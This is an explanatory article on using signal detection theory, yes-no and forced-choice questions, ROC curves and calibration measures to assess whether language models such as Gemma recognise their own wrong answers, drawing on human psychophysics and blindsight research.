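# Yes-no and forced-choice questions for finding out whether an AI model knows when it is wrong

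## Yes-no questions, forced choices and calibration

A yes-no question asks a responder to judge a single item, as in "Is this answer correct?" A forced choice presents two items and requires the responder to pick one, without the option of answering "neither" or "don't know". Both formats come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures what people can detect and tell apart. Researchers now ask language models the same kinds of question to find out whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. A model that reliably flags its errors would let users check only the answers it flags.

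Some models answer yes nearly every time they are asked whether their own answers are correct. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether that answer was correct. About three quarters of the answers were right. Gemma answered yes for 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones.

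When asked whether its wrong answers are correct, a model may say yes to most of them for either of two reasons. It may be unable to distinguish wrong answers from right ones because both affect its computations in the same way. Or wrong answers may register as weaker, but the model is biased towards yes and says no only when the weakness is extreme. Anyone using the verdicts needs to know which explanation applies. A different question or a stricter reading of the model's output can correct a bias, but rewording the question will not help if the model cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

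### Evidence, threshold and the four outcomes

Signal detection theory separates these two conditions. It grew in the 1950s out of the mathematics of signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists soon adopted it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with a person on a foggy street who has to decide whether someone is walking towards them. Faint footsteps and a vague outline combine into a single strength of evidence, which varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same. The person has to turn that strength into a yes or a no.

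For self-assessment, the quantity is the strength of the responder's evidence that an answer is right. Right answers have more of it on average. But some right answers look shaky and some wrong ones look solid, so a plot of the evidence shows two bell curves that overlap, one for wrong answers and, further along, one for right answers. The theory assumes that the responder has a threshold somewhere on this line and answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. Four outcomes are possible:

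| | Responder answers "yes, correct" | Responder answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | hit | miss |
| The answer is wrong | false alarm | correct rejection |

In this setting, a "false alarm" is an error that the responder has let through, although the name suggests a needless warning.

Two proportions contain all the information in the table. The hit rate H is the share of right answers that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of wrong answers that get a yes. The function z links these rates to the curves behind them. It converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Spreadsheets have z built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

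Now put the average evidence for wrong answers at 0, give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and let d' be the average for right answers. If the threshold sits at k, the share of wrong answers above it gives z(FA) = −k, and the share of right answers above it gives z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting removes k:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

This is the sensitivity, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and the threshold has dropped out of it. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, k − d'/2, which works out as:

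c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

At c = 0 the responder favours neither reply. A negative c means that the threshold lies low and the responder leans towards yes.

Take three invented models, each of which has judged 1,000 of its right answers and 1,000 of its wrong ones.

| Model | Yes to right answers | Yes to wrong answers | d' | c | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 977 | 841 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 57% |
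| B | 691 | 309 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| C | 977 | 977 | 0 | −2.0 | 50% |

A and C both endorse nearly everything, but A has exactly as much evidence about its errors as B, while C has none. The share of correct verdicts nevertheless makes A look closer to C than to B. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, the difference between them and the proportion correct all mix sensitivity with response bias. For Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34 (the rounded percentages above give slightly smaller values). Gemma therefore has real evidence about its errors and a strong bias towards yes.

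A lean towards yes can be justified. Landy derives the best threshold, c, from how common each kind of item is and how bad each kind of mistake is. When both mistakes are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wrong to right answers, divided by d'. A responder with Gemma's sensitivity that is right three times in four should therefore have a c of about −0.66. Gemma's lean is about twice as large as its success rate justifies. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than doubting a right one, the best c is higher still.

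The function z is infinite at 0 and at 1, so a model that confirms all its right answers has no finite d'. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. Another remedy, which may work better, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of right answers and of wrong answers, whether or not a rate is extreme. With either remedy, large values of d' are suspect because they depend partly on the number of cases. A model that confirms all its right answers gets z(H) = 2.58 if there are 100 of them and 3.29 if there are 1,000.

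Authors also differ over signs and names. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some leave out the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning. Landy measures the criterion from the average of the noise curve (here, the wrong answers) instead of the midpoint. In his worked example, with 47 hits in 60 and 21 false alarms in 60, this gives +0.385, while the midpoint formula gives −0.20, a slight lean towards yes. Kumaran and colleagues call their c of −1.34 "conservative", although the standard word for a negative c is "liberal". Studies also define a hit differently. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to a model's decisions about when to act, and counts a hit when the model acts and should have. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, reserve d' for the original task, such as telling positive sentences from negative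 ones. For self-assessment they use meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. It is safest to recompute everything from the raw counts, where a paper gives them.

### Why a forced choice needs no threshold

In a forced-choice question, the responder sees two answers, one right and one wrong, and has to pick the right one. The sensible rule is to pick the answer with more evidence for it, which requires no threshold. A general readiness to answer yes acts like a constant added to the evidence for every answer, so it doesn't change the difference between the two.

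The predicted accuracy follows in three steps. The evidence for the right answer varies around d' with a variance of 1, and the evidence for the wrong answer varies around 0 with a variance of 1. The difference between them therefore varies around d', and because the variances of independent quantities add up, it has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The responder picks correctly whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is:

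forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. It is the inverse of z. The formula predicts 76% accuracy for models A and B, which have d' = 1, and 50% for model C, which is the same as guessing. Forced choice therefore separates A from C, which the raw yes-no verdicts barely do. At d' = 2 the predicted accuracy is 92%.

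Model B would score 76% on forced choices and only 69% on yes-no questions, with the same evidence behind both. A forced choice is easier because the responder has two pieces of evidence to work with. A higher forced-choice score is therefore not a sign of hidden knowledge unless the difference remains after both scores are converted to d'.

The formula rests on three assumptions.

- Equal variance: the evidence for right answers spreads as widely as the evidence for wrong ones. If the spreads differ, the difference between two items still follows a bell curve, but its standard deviation is no longer √2.
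- Independent evidence: the evidence for one item carries no information about the evidence for the other. Two answers to the same question may well break this assumption, since a familiar topic can make both look plausible. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, a d' of 1 yields 84% instead of 76%, because what the two items share cancels out of the comparison.
- No preference for a position: the responder does not favour the item that comes first, or the one labelled A. If a preference for one position is worth one standard deviation of evidence, a responder with d' = 1 scores 92% when the right answer is in that position and 50% when it is in the other, or 71% overall.

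Landy argues that a forced choice removes only the lean towards yes, and that people often favour one of the two positions, although psychologists often describe the format as free of bias. Because a forced choice involves no threshold, it also gives no information about c, so anyone who needs to know how many errors a model will miss in use still has to ask the yes-no question.

### The ROC curve and the area theorem

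One pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a responder at one threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The better the evidence, the further the curve bulges towards the top left corner. Models A and B sit on the same curve, with A near the top right corner, where the responder says yes to almost everything, and B in the middle. Model C sits on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

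With people, an experimenter can trace the curve by asking for confidence ratings instead of a yes or no. Five levels of confidence give four thresholds, because the experimenter can count only the top level as a yes, then the top two, the top three and the top four.

The area under this curve is the AUROC. It is 0.5 for a responder without any evidence and 1 for perfect separation. An area below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have more evidence behind them than right ones. The choice of threshold cannot cause this. In 1964 the psychologist David Green showed that the area equals the proportion of forced choices that an unbiased responder would get right. This result, the area theorem, holds for evidence distributions of any shape, not only bell curves.

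For example, suppose three right answers have evidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so a responder that always picks the higher score is correct five times out of six, or 83%. The area under the ROC curve for these five answers is also five sixths.

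Landy sketches the general proof by dividing the area between the curve and the false-alarm axis into thin horizontal strips, one for each position of the threshold. Each strip runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot. Its height is the probability that the evidence for a right answer falls exactly at that position. Its length is one minus the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the evidence for a wrong answer falls below that position. Multiplying height by length and adding up the strips gives the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has more evidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. An unbiased forced choice succeeds in exactly those cases.

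The theorem connects the AUROC reported in machine-learning papers to results from forced-choice experiments. An AUROC of 0.76 for a model's confidence predicts 76% correct forced choices between a randomly drawn right answer and a randomly drawn wrong one. This prediction may not hold if an experimenter pairs two answers to the same question, because the AUROC is calculated across all questions.

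The ROC curve also provides a check on d'. If the two bell curves have the same spread, the ROC curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 when both axes are in units of z. If the spreads differ, the slope is not 1, and d' changes with the threshold. Suppose that wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and right answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The d' formula gives 1 with the threshold at 0 and 2 with the threshold at 2, even though the evidence is the same. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of rates is not enough to detect this, because the test needs several thresholds. When graded responses are available, the AUROC is the safer measure.

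### How a language model produces a yes or a no

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), for instance, the text consists of a question, the model's answer and the follow-up "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The model might then give "Yes" a probability of 0.72, "No" 0.18 and all other tokens together 0.10. The software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by probability. With random draws, this model would reply "Yes" four times as often as "No".

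These token probabilities provide graded evidence from a single yes-no question. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI, and measured the evidence as the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. The natural threshold is 0, where the two answers are equally likely. With these values, an analyst can also try every other threshold, draw the whole ROC curve and calculate d' from its area as √2 × z(AUROC). A single randomly sampled reply provides much less information, because sampling adds noise to the evidence.

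Laubrock added the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, with and without a leading space. He excluded conditions from the main comparisons if a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answers combined. For models that write out their reasoning before they reply, he inserted an empty, closed reasoning section so that the next word had to be the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

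The token probability of "Yes" and a stated confidence such as "80% sure" can be read as the probability that the answer is right only if they are calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right.

The most common measure of the gap is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over the bins, weighting each by its share of the answers:

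expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 75%, which leaves a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, and the second bin has no gap. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The error depends partly on how one divides the answers into bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen, from the same confidence scores on the same questions.

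Discrimination, unlike calibration, is the extent to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC measures it using only the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUROC because models' stated confidence scores are often off in scale but still carry information in their order.

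A responder can rank its right answers above its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean imagine one that gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but if half of its answers are wrong, its expected calibration error is 0.495, which is very high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite case. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

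On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that models put into words with how much their repeated answers to the same question agreed. Once converted to probabilities, the worded confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the overall success rate, much like the forecaster. But it separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. Alongside calibration error, *CALIBER* (2026) reports the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and depends on both calibration and discrimination.

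A forced choice alone shows which answer the responder considers more likely to be correct, but not how likely. A responder that picks answer A over answer B may have 99% confidence in A and 98% in B, or 30% in A and 5% in B. It has to pick one even when both answers are wrong.

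## What the two kinds of question show in people

In a common eye test, people press a button whenever they see a faint spot of light. The result of this yes-no test depends on how sure someone wants to be before pressing, so laboratories usually present two intervals, one with a spot and one without, and ask which contained it. *Are you sure?* (Bedggood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) describes this forced-choice method as the gold standard for accuracy, but inefficient. Someone who saw nothing still picks the right interval half the time, so each correct choice gives less information, and the test needs about twice as many trials as a yes-no test.

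Experiments have cast doubt on two assumptions behind this argument for the forced choice: that people use the same evidence in both formats, and that choosing between two items adds no bias of its own.

### From single statements to pairs

Suppose someone is 80% confident in statement A and 40% confident in an unrelated statement B, and then learns that exactly one of them is true. McKenzie, Wixted and colleagues worked out how confident that person should now be in each statement, and tested whether people's actual confidence matches, in *Relation Between Confidence in Yes-No and Forced-Choice Tasks* (2001).

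If the statements are independent, the chance that only A is true is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and the chance that only B is true is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The news rules out the other two cases, in which both or neither are true. A is therefore true in 48 of the remaining 56 cases, so confidence in A should rise to 86% and confidence in B should fall to 14%. The rule is simpler in odds. A has odds of 4 to 1, B has odds of 2 to 3, and dividing one by the other gives 6 to 1:

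odds of A in the pair = odds of A alone / odds of B alone

Signal detection theory gives the same formula for a responder who uses the evidence optimally. If people followed this formula, a researcher could ask for their confidence in single statements and calculate their forced-choice confidence without presenting pairs.

McKenzie and colleagues compared this normative model with three others. Each of the three has a weight, w, that ranges from 0, when people ignore the competing statement, to 1, when they take it fully into account. The multiplicative model raises the odds of the competitor to the power w, so it matches the normative model when w is 1. The table applies all four models to the example.

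| Model | What happens to confidence | A, from 80% | B, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | The odds are divided | 86% | 14% |
| Multiplicative (w = 0.55) | The competitor's odds count for less | 83% | 24% |
| Linear (w = 1) | The difference stays the same and the sum becomes 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Ratio (w = 1) | The ratio stays the same and the sum becomes 100% | 67% | 33% |

In the first experiment, 78 students saw only numbers. They imagined that a pair such as 90 and 50 was their own confidence in two unseen statements. They then revised both values after learning that exactly one of the statements was true. This let the experimenters cover every combination of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In the second experiment, 100 students rated 60 real statements, such as "Jonathan Swift wrote *Gulliver's Travels*", and then rated them again in 30 pairs without seeing their earlier ratings. Nearly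 all the pairs combined different subjects, to keep the statements independent. In both experiments, the experimenters told half of the students that the two values in a pair must add up to 100.

The normative model failed in both experiments, with and without the instruction, because people gave the competing statement too little weight. Without the instruction, the best-fitting w in the multiplicative model was 0.54 in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second. At that weight, the person in the example gets 83% and 24%, which total 107% even though exactly one statement is true. Random error in the ratings doesn't seem to explain this. When McKenzie and colleagues simulated people who followed the normative rule but gave noisy ratings, the estimate of w fell only to about 0.9. Some students, though, may not have fully believed that one statement in each pair had to be false.

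The ratio model also failed. It fitted at most 15% of the students best in any group. The multiplicative and linear models did better, and which of them fitted more students depended partly on the instruction. In the first experiment, the multiplicative model fitted 81% of the uninstructed students best, while the linear model fitted 64% of the instructed ones best. Given 90 and 30, the uninstructed group on average raised the 90 and the instructed group lowered it, even though the instruction looked like a harmless clarification. The second experiment separated the two models less clearly.

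Averages can hide such incoherence. In the first experiment, the uninstructed students' two values added up to 101.8 on average, close to the ideal of 100, but the sum for a typical pair was about 16 points too high or too low.

These experiments measured people's confidence, not which statement they picked. An experiment by Bender (1998), which McKenzie and colleagues discuss, suggests that choices have the same weakness. Doctoral students in history and English literature chose between two statements, one from each field. They relied on the statement from the field they knew better instead of comparing their confidence in the two. A forced choice loses part of its predicted advantage when the responder looks mainly at one of the two items.

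### Choosing between two of one's own decisions

Psychologists have adapted the forced choice to measure how well people judge their own answers. In a confidence forced choice, a person makes two decisions and then says which is more likely to be right. Barthelmé and Mamassian developed the format. De Gardelle and Mamassian have used versions of it, as have Peters and Lau. *Age-related differences in visual confidence are driven by individual differences* describes a typical trial, in which a person decides which of two striped patches has the higher contrast, does the same for a second pair, and then picks the decision they feel more confident about.

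A forced choice removes the need for a confidence scale. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5. *Measuring the perception and metacognition of time* recommends a forced choice for these reasons. Someone who is cautious about everything will give low ratings throughout, but can still pick the better of two decisions.

A bias that affects the two decisions differently survives, however. Men and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, gave participants 0.8 seconds to look for a small target in each of two noisy images. Participants said whether each image contained the target, and then chose the answer they were more confident about. In about half of the trials, one answer was right and the other wrong. Participants chose the right one 57% of the time, not far below their 61% accuracy in the search itself.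 The result varied greatly with what the two answers were:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Participants chose the right one |
|---|---|---|
| "present" | "absent" | 71% |
| "present" | "present" | 62% |
| "absent" | "absent" | 52% |
| "absent" | "present" | 44% |

Participants tended to choose "present" answers, whether or not those answers were right. Someone who always did so would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom row, so the 71% overstates how well people recognised their errors. This preference doesn't affect the two middle rows, where both answers are the same. When both answers were "absent", participants did no better than chance at telling an overlooked target from an empty image. The 62% for two "present" answers comes from only seven participants and was not quite statistically significant.

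Participants also favoured answers about smaller images, which were easier to search. A person can use this cue without insight into how a particular search went. Even perfect insight would not produce a perfect score, because some right answers are lucky guesses. When participants' gaze never came within two or three degrees of the target, they reported it about as often as they reported targets that weren't there. Their reports of targets that were present count as right, but they had no more evidence for these than for their false reports.

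### Saying no and choosing correctly

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people blind in part of their field of view. Some of these patients deny seeing anything there, yet do far better than chance when they have to choose, for instance, which of two time intervals contained a shape. This is called blindsight. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost the vision on his right side after a traffic accident at age eight, but in some tests he can tell the direction of movement there almost perfectly.

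On the usual reading, GY perceives without awareness, and his "no" is an accurate report. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, defends an older alternative, that GY has a faint and unusual visual experience but demands much stronger evidence before he calls it seeing. His bias would then be the opposite of that of Gemma, the model that leans heavily towards yes. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, found that GY's criterion differed significantly between the two formats. According to Phillips, c was about 2 for yes-no questions and about 0 for forced choices. A criterion of 2 on yes-no questions is enough to produce the basic pattern. With a d' of 2, a person using that criterion would say yes to only 16% of the targets and give almost no false alarms, but would get 92% of forced choices right on the same evidence.

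After conversion, d' was the same in both formats for moving targets, but for static ones GY's forced choices showed more sensitivity than his yes-no answers. A high threshold alone can't explain that gap, because it would leave d' the same in both formats. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two macaques with damage to this part of the brain, but not when they showed faint stimuli to the monkeys' unaffected side. *The nature of blindsight* presents the gap as a sign that some visual information is available for choosing between options but not for detecting a stimulus.

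Phillips explains the gap by a threshold that moves from trial to trial, a suggestion that Azzopardi and Cowey also made. A yes-no answer depends on the evidence minus the threshold, so variation in the threshold adds to variation in the evidence. If the threshold varies with a standard deviation of s, measured in standard deviations of the evidence, then:

apparent d' = true d' / √(1 + s²)

With s = 1, a true d' of 2 is measured as 1.41. A forced choice has no threshold to vary, so it doesn't lose sensitivity this way. A lower d' in yes-no answers can therefore result from an inconsistent responder as well as from missing evidence.

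Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, doubt that a reporting habit can account for the patients' denials. In one experiment, researchers weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, which suggests that general caution doesn't explain the difference. But on the blind side his high bets were less closely related to whether he was right, so although he knew he was doing well overall, he had less idea which answers were right.

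Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light as well as other drivers by the position of the lamp, without seeing the colours as they do. GY may likewise have an experience that guides his choices but doesn't count it as seeing. Phillips gives a similar account of a task in which GY had to name the location where a pattern had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patterns, he wrongly named the actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). Some researchers concluded that he could not have been conscious of the pattern, since he would then have avoided it. But he would make the same errors if he picked the stronger signal by default, switched only when he judged that he saw something, and had a high threshold for that judgment.

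The two sides also disagree about what a criterion is. Michel and Lau argue that it can be part of perception, so signals below a certain level may produce no experience, whatever a person decides to report. The formulas cannot settle this, because a change in experience and a change in reporting can shift c in the same way. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in experiments with 505 people. Participants either reported whether a faint pattern was present or adjusted a second pattern until it looked the same. People said "present" more often when the pattern was more common or misses were penalised more heavily, but modelling of their adjustments indicated that the pattern looked no different to them. A cue that drew attention to the correct place did change how the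 pattern looked.

The blindsight evidence comes from very few patients, and they may differ. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, concluded from finer-grained reports of awareness that another patient, GR, had degraded conscious vision. For judging self-assessments, whether these patients see consciously matters less than GY's results with static targets. Those results show that yes-no answers can carry less usable information than forced choices from the same responder, even after correcting for a constant tendency to answer no.

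### Preferences for one interval

People asked which of two intervals contains a target often do better when it is in one interval than in the other. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), a reanalysis of published data, found that these order effects were strong and common, contrary to the standard theory. However, Men and Schütz found that their participants showed no preference for the first or second image when making confidence choices.

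The usual explanation for interval bias is a constant preference for one interval. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) proposes instead that people are undecided when the two intervals seem nearly equal, and then guess one interval more often than the other. Suppose an observer is right in 70% of trials, wrong in 10% and undecided in 20%, and answers "second" in four out of five undecided trials. Accuracy is then 86% when the target comes second and 74% when it comes first. The average is 80%, the same as with fair guessing. Presenting each order equally often thus gives an undistorted score if the bias comes only from guessing, but the score is too low if people have a constant preference.

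The conversion between yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity is also less reliable in people than the formula suggests. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney tested it in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* by reanalysing seventeen experiments from three laboratories. Phillips reports that they found "little reason" to accept the √2 rule. Michel and Lau suspect that some apparent violations come from calculating yes-no d' assuming equal spreads, and they recommend measuring the whole ROC curve. Azzopardi and Cowey did this when they tested GY, and the rule held on his good side.

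### How the response format changes overconfidence

Juslin, Winman and Olsson note that when people answer a question such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population and state their confidence, their average confidence tends to exceed the share of correct answers. The size of this gap depends on how the question is asked. In a forced-choice question, people pick one of the two countries and give their confidence on a half-range scale, from 50% to 100%. In a graded yes-no question, they see one statement, "Finland has more people than Zambia", and give the probability that it is true on a full-range scale, from 0% to 100%.

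Random errors in turning a belief into a number can make the same person look more overconfident on the full-range scale than on the half-range scale. For example, someone who has no idea about the answer, and whose reports are equally often ten points too high or too low, will report 60% or 40% on the full-range scale. An analyst reads 40% as 60% confidence that the statement is false, so the person appears to be 60% confident but is right half the time, which is ten points of overconfidence. On the half-range scale, reports can't fall below 50%, so they average 55% and the person appears overconfident by five points. Data from people also show more overconfidence on the full-range scale.

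The difference is larger when people have to produce a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains Zambia's population. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, cites several studies, including Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999), in which people's probability judgments were often fairly realistic but their ranges were extremely overconfident. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which this overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that the same ranges contained the true value. An overconfidence score from one format therefore cannot be used in place of a score from another, even for the same person and facts.

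## Asking a model whether its own answer is right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced the procedure of showing a model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters from the AI company Anthropic. Their prompt showed a "proposed answer" and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. They read off the model's probability for option (A), which they called P(True), instead of waiting for a reply.

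The largest model's answers were right far more often when it gave them a P(True) above 50% than they were overall. Without examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding up to twenty examples of judged answers helped, but it improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model's own answers are especially hard for it to judge because they tend to seem plausible to it. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier to judge for models of every size. Judgments also improved when the prompt first listed five of the model's own attempts at the question, at least for short answers. The list gives the model something to compare the answer with, which an ordinary yes-no question doesn't provide.

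### Gemma's verdicts on its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues used the same procedure in the experiment in which Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, then immediately rated its confidence by picking one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked it to say whether the answer was right by replying Y or N. In a third prompt, they added this verdict and asked Gemma what it believed the correct answer was. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers.

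The rounded rates give a d' of 1.59 and a c of −1.26, instead of the published 1.67 and −1.34. Elsewhere in the study, Gemma flagged 540 of 1,764 errors (31%), which implies a false-alarm rate closer to 69%.

Gemma rarely answered "no", but a "no" was informative because about 85% of the answers it rejected were wrong. A "yes" added little, because about 81% of the answers it endorsed were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers.

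Gemma usually failed to fix the errors it flagged. In the third step it changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had flagged, and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. About a third of the changes in each group produced a right answer. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.63, almost the same as Gemma's, and a c of −0.83, a weaker lean towards yes. The lean also depends on the task. When Gemma had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it endorsed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones in the "neutral" category. That gives a d' of 0.53 and a c of +0.15, a slight lean towards no. The analysis left out the other two categories because Gemma endorsed nearly all its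 answers there, so the +0.15 does not describe its lean on the task as a whole.

### Wrong answers that Gemma did not write

For 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong answers, or foils: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated field. They also changed "your answer" in the prompt to "the candidate's answer".

| Answer shown to Gemma | Yes to wrong answers | d' | c |
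|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong foil | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The lean towards yes seems to fade as the wrong answers become less plausible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it reflects how hard an answer is to judge rather than a fixed tendency to endorse. However, a fixed threshold would produce much the same numbers in the first three rows. Gemma endorsed about 97% or 98% of right answers in each of them, so its threshold stayed roughly two standard deviations below the average evidence for a right answer. Less plausible wrong answers have less evidence behind them, which moves the midpoint between the two curves down towards the threshold. This brings c closer to 0 even if the threshold hasn't changed. The d' of 5.08 in the last row rests on rates so close to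 0 and 1 that its exact value means little.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Gemma was able to answer most of these questions correctly, so it could reject a foil because it had a better answer. When it replaced a foil, its new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. But its own wrong answers all came from questions it had just got wrong.

### Evidence for a separate evaluation

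A model that judges an answer solely by the token probabilities that produced it can still have good reason to doubt it, since even the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%. Kumaran and colleagues go too far in arguing that such a model could never detect an error. Their reason is that the answer it chose is always the most probable one. They propose instead that a model evaluates the answer after finishing it, much as a person who fails to recall a name can still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

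The data favour the view that the model evaluates its answer separately from generating it. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the answer's token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would flag as wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Its stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They applied it at the line break after the answer, where Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not yet the request to verify. The probe predicted Gemma's later verdict on whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.99 across all answers and 0.96 among wrong ones. The verdict was therefore largely determined by that point. Because the probe predicted the verdict and not the answer's correctness, these figures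 don't mean that Gemma has near-perfect hidden knowledge of its errors.

A second probe, trained to predict which corrections would succeed, had an AUROC of 0.61 on the wrong answers that Gemma changed. On the same answers, Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict predicted success at close to chance. So Gemma's activations contain a little information about which errors it can fix, and that information is missing from its replies.

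To test whether the verdict depends on the activations at the line break, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages on 1,000 questions, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging. Its d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single middle layer, raised d' to 0.89. In an otherwise intact model, removing the information at the line break had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Removing both did more damage in some layers than removing the answer token alone. The activations at the line break can therefore support error detection but aren't necessary for it.

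### What Gemma's evidence would be worth in a forced choice

How much better could Gemma do with the evidence it already has? If right and wrong answers count equally, its yes-no verdicts are correct 65% of the time. The formulas for two bell curves with equal spread show what a d' of 1.67 would allow:

| Question | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-no with Gemma's threshold | (98% + 32%)/2 | 65% |
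| Yes-no with the threshold in the middle | Φ(1.67/2) | 80% |
| Forced choice | Φ(1.67/√2) | 88% |

Removing the model's bias towards answering yes accounts for the rise from 65% to 80%, and showing it a second answer accounts for the further rise to 88%. The 88% is only a prediction, because Kumaran and colleagues did not run a forced-choice test.

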